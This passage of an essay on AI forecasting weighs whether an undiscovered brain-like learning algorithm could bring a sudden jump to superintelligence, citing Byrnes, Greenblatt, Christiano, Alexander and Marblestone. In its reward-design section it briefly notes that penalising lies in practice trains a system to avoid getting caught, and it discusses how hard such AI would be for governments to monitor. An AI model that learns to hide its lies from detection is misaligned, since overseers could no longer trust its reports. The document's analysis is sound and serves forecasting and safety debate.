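The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker than it looks. AI Impacts notes that evolution was not selecting for skill at physics or engineering, so the human lead in these fields is little evidence of how hard the last evolutionary step was. Much of the lead may also come from language, which lets people build on one another's ideas, rather than from better individual brains. The second point matters less for a machine, because one that could learn as people do could learn from everything they have written.

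A reader who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, doubted that the cortex is the part AI is missing. The reader thought the cortex does roughly what a Transformer does, building a large predictive model of the world, and that language models lack the rest of the brain. AGI would then be a language model with extra parts attached. Byrnes argues that AI researchers already know about most of those parts, such as feedback loops and temporal-difference learning, and use them wherever they help.

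### What language models do differently

Byrnes next argues that language models do not run the brain's algorithm and that their power comes almost entirely from imitation. If one phrase often follows another in a model's training text, the model will produce the second after the first, whereas a person who hears a friend say something puzzling will ask what it means. Imitation brings useful abilities quickly, but Byrnes thinks it becomes unclear how a model can go further once it has absorbed what people already know. By contrast, children who grow up without a grammatical language to copy can create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

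In 2025 Byrnes was confident that language models would never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. He didn't expect reinforcement learning on checkable problems to change this. He used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem can stay unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, but the next year Claude and a mathematician proved it. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning can evidently take a model beyond existing human knowledge, at least where a computer can check the answers. Byrnes can still point to tasks without such checks, such as his own test of founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help.

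Another objection is that engineers have built several rivals to the Transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM, Mamba and Based, that roughly match it without clearly overtaking it. A reader took this to mean that all of them share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scaling. He also thought that people waiting for a "simple core of intelligence" overlook how simple training a language model already is. He cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

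A second reader reasonably answered that the bottleneck might lie in the approach these designs share. All of them use backpropagation to learn to predict the next word of similar text, so comparing them holds constant what Byrnes wants to change. He adds that architecture can matter a good deal even within this approach. In OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling, LSTMs and Transformers followed different curves as compute grew. The newer designs' similar performance is evidence against expecting a leap from rearranging a language model again, but it is little evidence either way about a different way of learning.

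### One graphics card or a data centre

Byrnes guesses that a single consumer graphics card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the compute used for the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth of that would be 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, a common type of data-centre chip, would need 23 days to perform that many operations at their combined peak speed of about 10¹⁶ a second. Byrnes expects researchers to use roughly that much hardware and finish in a couple of weeks.

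The figure is a guess based on his opinions about what the brain computes, but it is not absurd. A participant in the discussion estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, 15 times the first figure. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025, and it is roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If either number is about right, researchers have had enough hardware for years and lack only the algorithm. Estimates for whole-brain emulation are far higher, but an emulation has to reproduce every neuron, which a learning algorithm would not need to do.

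This step also determines the size of the jump. At the recent growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, compute increases about 1.3 million-fold in ten years. The jump would therefore equal ten years of growth if a brain-like system used 2 × 10²² operations and a language model needed about 2.7 × 10²⁸ to match it, which is more than a thousand times what GPT-4 took. Byrnes believes no amount of compute would let a language model match such a system, so his forecast easily counts as a discontinuity, unlike anything in AI so far.

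Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the most thorough objection in a comment on the essay. He argued that the first working version of a brain-like algorithm will probably be poor. It might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, but its developers could make up for that by running it on a huge cluster of chips. Greenblatt expects somebody to do this and use the result to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine early versions with language models, in which case the new method would blend into the existing trend.

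Byrnes replies that researchers work on efficiency while their algorithms are still toys. Nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months of programming could shorten it to weeks. By the time a brain-like system did anything remarkable, much of the work that Greenblatt expects to take years would already be finished.

The history of AI mostly favours Greenblatt here. Later training techniques removed most of the 1989 digit reader's errors, and engineers were still finding large savings in language models years after the models became famous. But the people doing this work had no working example of an efficient image classifier or language model to study, whereas researchers developing a brain-like algorithm can study the brain. Byrnes thinks that once somebody understood the main idea, others could quickly pick up the brain's remaining tricks from the 100,000 or so papers that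 describe it in detail. Greenblatt considers that possible but unlikely.

### From "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence

Byrnes expects that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence will require 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, allows millions of person-years for the same stretch. Byrnes expects it to take at most two years, and he does not rule out that a single training run could pass both points in the same week.

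Byrnes measures this estimate from the point when the system first does something impressive that language models cannot do, and he accepts that getting there may take decades of hard work. Before then, he expects the approach to look like probabilistic programming today, a niche method that has some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but that most people ignore.

Byrnes gives three main reasons for the small number besides the simplicity of the algorithm. First, a brain-like system has no human text to imitate, so it must reach human understanding by itself, and whatever gets it that far should get it further. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, needed little extra work to get from good to superhuman. Second, anyone who has the algorithm has obvious ways to improve on a human brain, such as adding neurons, running it faster or making copies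 that share what they learn. Third, a slow advance would require a bottleneck, and Byrnes can't think of one that would let the system be impressive but keep it from becoming superintelligent through hundreds of person-years of work.

By Greenblatt's reading of the published curves, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best Go player to above the best between hours 15 and 40 of training. He warns that progress within one run looks misleadingly fast. Allowing for this, he estimates that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman level takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. Chess and Go programs also spent many years within the human range before surpassing it.

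In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt (2025) expects slower returns for AI in general. Once systems match the top humans, he thinks ten times the compute will add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, going three standard deviations beyond the best human takes about 300 times the compute, or four years of ordinary growth.

Whether needing 300 times more compute slows a group down depends on how much it already uses. A group that reached human level with ten chips could make that increase in weeks by renting 3,000. A company that needed its largest data centre to reach human level would have to wait for new ones to be built. So the dispute about how quickly a brain-like system would pass through the human range is largely a dispute about how much compute the first good one will need.

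Greenblatt attached probabilities to several of these outcomes in another comment:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks | About 3% |
| A sudden jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress occurs before AI can fully automate AI research | About 10% |
| Such a jump occurs at some point before extreme superintelligence | About 20% |
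| Language models essentially scale to AGI or to fully automated AI research, if AGI arrives before 2035 | About 65% |

For the first estimate, the small team must also succeed before any larger, better-equipped group has built powerful AI, and other developers must not be deliberately holding back for a long period, for instance because of regulation. Greenblatt said the 3% was his own current view and not very stable. In a formal forecast he would go slightly higher, to give some weight to the views of people who find the scenario more likely.

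Greenblatt's 3% is for a change within two weeks, whereas Byrnes allows up to two years, so it isn't a judgment of Byrnes's prediction, though people sometimes treat it as one. Greenblatt's 10% is closer to what Byrnes has in mind, but it covers jumps from any source, and a jump worth two years of progress is far smaller than the one Byrnes expects.

Greenblatt also thinks past investment in AI is modest evidence against a sudden arrival. People who expected gradual progress correctly predicted that companies would invest heavily in AI long before it became superintelligent, while people who expected a leap made almost no prediction about this. He treats the evidence as favouring gradual progress by about two to one. At that ratio, someone who had thought a leap 50% likely should lower their estimate to 33%, and someone who had been 90% sure should still be about 82% sure.

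### Secrets in a crowded field

Byrnes associates Paul Christiano with the objection that if a much better algorithm existed, somebody would presumably have found it by now. Christiano debated the speed of AI progress with Eliezer Yudkowsky at length in 2021, and a transcript by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues records a later part of that discussion.

Christiano argues that making something valuable usually takes a great deal of work, and that the more valuable it would be, the more people are already working on it. The Wright brothers could invent the aeroplane with a tiny team because their first machine was nearly worthless. Aircraft became important only after decades of improvement by a growing industry. The longer many people have searched an area, the more confident Christiano is that the next big improvement will take a lot of effort. He considers this pattern extremely strong in large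 industries such as machine learning and semiconductors.

Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take much work, but said this might mean 20 or 200 people, and that core research teams often don't work well with more than about 50. He argued that Christiano's conclusion also requires assuming that the work costs something like $100 billion, that several companies will spend $10 billion first, and that they will see good returns along the way because there are no large thresholds.

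Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected to using the history of other technologies at all. He argued that no one in 1800 could have used the size of past ships and buildings to predict how destructive a bomb based on new physics would be. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought this history could still provide a starting point. If one technology in 20 had produced an extreme jump, he would start at 5% and then adjust for what he knew about the case. He considered "entirely new physics" a good reason to go higher, but he saw no such reason for AI because he didn't see why the human brain is a different kind of thing from a convolutional network.

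Byrnes offers what Shah was asking for, since an undiscovered learning algorithm in the cortex would be AI's version of new physics. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. His examples of inventions that could have come years earlier include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These are weak support for his case because no industry was spending billions to find them. Nuclear chain reactions are a better example, because physicists could not have produced one before they understood the nucleus. A similar gap in understanding may be holding back AI.

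The history of AI falls between the two positions. Even a busy field can miss a simple idea, as researchers had attention for almost three years before they used the Transformer. Backpropagation took longer, although far fewer people were looking for it. But the Transformer gave about the same gain as three years of growth in compute, and nothing a crowded field has overlooked since has come close to what Byrnes describes.

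### The wait for a new paradigm

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that doubting language models will lead to AGI is not a reason to conclude, as many do, that AGI must be far away. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The Transformer appeared nine years before his essay, so the typical wait for another advance of that size is nine more years. For an advance the size of modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the wait is 16 years.

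These are middle estimates, and the wait could be much shorter. In one common version of the rule, if *a* years have passed since the last advance, the chance of another within *r* years is:

r / (a + r)

With a = 9, the chance reaches 25% after three years, since 3/(3 + 9) = 0.25. With a = 16, it takes a little over five years. These results match Alexander's figures, and he notes that people who expect language models to become AGI often give similar dates. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that superintelligence was 5 to 25 years away.

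The rule is crude because it depends on a single date, and whoever applies it chooses which advance to count from. Alexander also lists the reasoning models of 2024 as a landmark, and counting from those gives a 25% chance of another such advance within eight months. An advance as big as the Transformer also need not come from studying the brain, and it may not be enough for AGI. The estimate is still enough to support his point that "we need a new paradigm" is a weak reason to feel safe for decades.

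He does not expect the new paradigm to cause a jump. He thinks companies will have no reason to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, companies would spend a few confused months trying ideas they already had, and then progress would resume at about the same rate.

Alexander also argues that a new method would face little delay, because the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into building up compute, and that compute now exists. A company that bet on a new method in 2030 could quickly train it at the scale of a human brain. But having the compute ready would also make the change more abrupt, for the same reason that brain emulation would be more abrupt if computers were ready long before the neuron models. Progress would continue at the old rate only if the new method happened to be about as good, at full scale, as the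 language models it replaced.

### Who is looking

Christiano's argument applies to AI as a whole, which a huge number of people work on. It applies less well to brain-like learning algorithms. A company whose language models improve every few months has little reason to put its best people on an approach that does nothing useful yet. Byrnes likewise expects the next paradigm to attract little attention or money until it can do something that language models can't.

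Individual brain-inspired projects can be very cheap (HRM-Text cost about $1,500), but Byrnes says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. Most of that money paid for recordings, maps, simulations and chips. Few people seem to be turning theories of the cortex into general learning programs and testing them against strong baselines, and his forecast depends on that work succeeding.

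A breakthrough in a neglected field is less likely in any given year, but more likely to be a surprise if it comes, because few outsiders would notice the partial results that came before it. A lack of visible progress in such a field is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is happening.

Governments would also find it hard to monitor the development of a brain-like algorithm. Byrnes thinks the path to brain-like AGI runs through researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results openly. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could afford to train it, so tracking giant data centres would help only a little. He says many of these researchers present their work as a safer alternative to language models, and he considers them sincere but mistaken. If Greenblatt is right that the first capable versions will need large clusters, regulators would have a much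 better chance of spotting them.

### Copying the brain's rewards

Adam Marblestone, who works on technology for studying the brain, thinks the most useful things to learn from it concern its training signal, which defines what counts as doing well. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he distinguishes this signal from a learning system's architecture and learning rule. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered those two but have explored training signals much less, and he expects neuroscience to have "surprises left to deliver" there.

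Marblestone also builds on Byrnes's division of the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and starts with almost no knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of fixed circuits that determine what the learning subsystem should learn and when. Survival and reproduction come too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution supplied rewards for intermediate steps. In Marblestone's examples, a beaver may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, and a young squirrel may be drawn to acorns, although the learning parts of their brains are built much the same way.

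People feel shame when they make a mistake in front of a respected colleague, even though a fixed circuit can't contain the concept "respected colleague". To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of "thought assessors". Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as crying or fleeing, from what the cortex is currently representing, so an innate reaction becomes attached to a learned concept.

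The evidence for the theory is suggestive. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect evolution to put many specialised instructions. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each serving different compartments of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer to an older bird's song, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. Marblestone acknowledges that researchers are far from confirming the theory in detail, and he thinks testing it would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

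Byrnes makes a related complaint in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He writes that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it, and that neuroscience has a similar imbalance. Choosing a reward is hard. For example, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because the program that applies it can only react to lies it detects.

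Better rewards may do more for an AI's motives than for its abilities. One common argument for studying the brain is that a person can learn to drive in about 30 hours. A reader of the essay answered that the learner benefits from years of experience of the physical world, senses shaped by evolution, and roads designed for human drivers. Rewards matter too, but in the reader's view they are not the main reason people learn to drive so quickly.

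Byrnes and Marblestone share a picture of the brain but disagree about what AI lacks. Byrnes thinks nobody has found the cortex's learning algorithm, while Marblestone thinks AI already has good enough learning rules. A single missing algorithm could make a large difference as soon as somebody found it, whereas hundreds of separate reward signals would more likely bring a series of small gains, because researchers must find each one in an animal and test it in a machine.

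### AI systems as researchers

All these forecasts could change if AI systems take over the research. Alexander expects AI systems to shorten the wait for a new paradigm below what Lindy's Law suggests. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt estimates that AI research will be fully automated in 2030 or 2031. He then expects a single year to bring as much progress as four or five years at the current pace. By the AI Impacts method, that would put AI three or four years ahead of trend, well short of a moderate discontinuity.

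Greenblatt's reasons concern the kind of work involved. A developer can train a model on thousands of small research tasks, such as making a little network reach a given score twice as fast, and measure the result each time. Improvements to networks usually add up without interfering with one another. Greenblatt also thinks machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does. Its most important concepts, such as scaling laws, take minutes to explain, and much of the difficulty lies in fixing bugs, choosing settings and judging which experiments will work.

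Greenblatt's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, was not fully convinced. He said AI systems had settled specific mathematical questions but had not come up with a new field such as group theory, and that a new way of thinking about learning might be more like inventing a field. Greenblatt replied that there is a continuum between the two kinds of achievement and that the systems are moving along it. If Greenblatt is wrong about how shallow machine learning is, a brain-like algorithm is the kind of discovery that automated research would make late.

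Byrnes predicted in 2025 that language models would help with the search only in the way other tools do, such as Google and the programming library PyTorch. He added that being wrong about this wouldn't matter much to him, since he mainly worries about what happens after someone or something finds the algorithm. The Riemann proof already makes the comparison look too modest.

Automated researchers could shorten some parts of the lag between a finding about the brain and a useful machine more than others. Fukushima's network came 18 years after the wiring scheme it was based on, and a program that reads the literature and tests every idea it can turn into code might close such a gap in days. Experiments on living animals would still take time. According to Greenblatt, researchers could probably have got interesting results in mathematics by training GPT-3 to reason, years before anyone made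 the method work, if they had got enough of the details right. Some brain-inspired ideas that people tried and dropped may also have failed only because the details were wrong, and automated researchers could try them all again.
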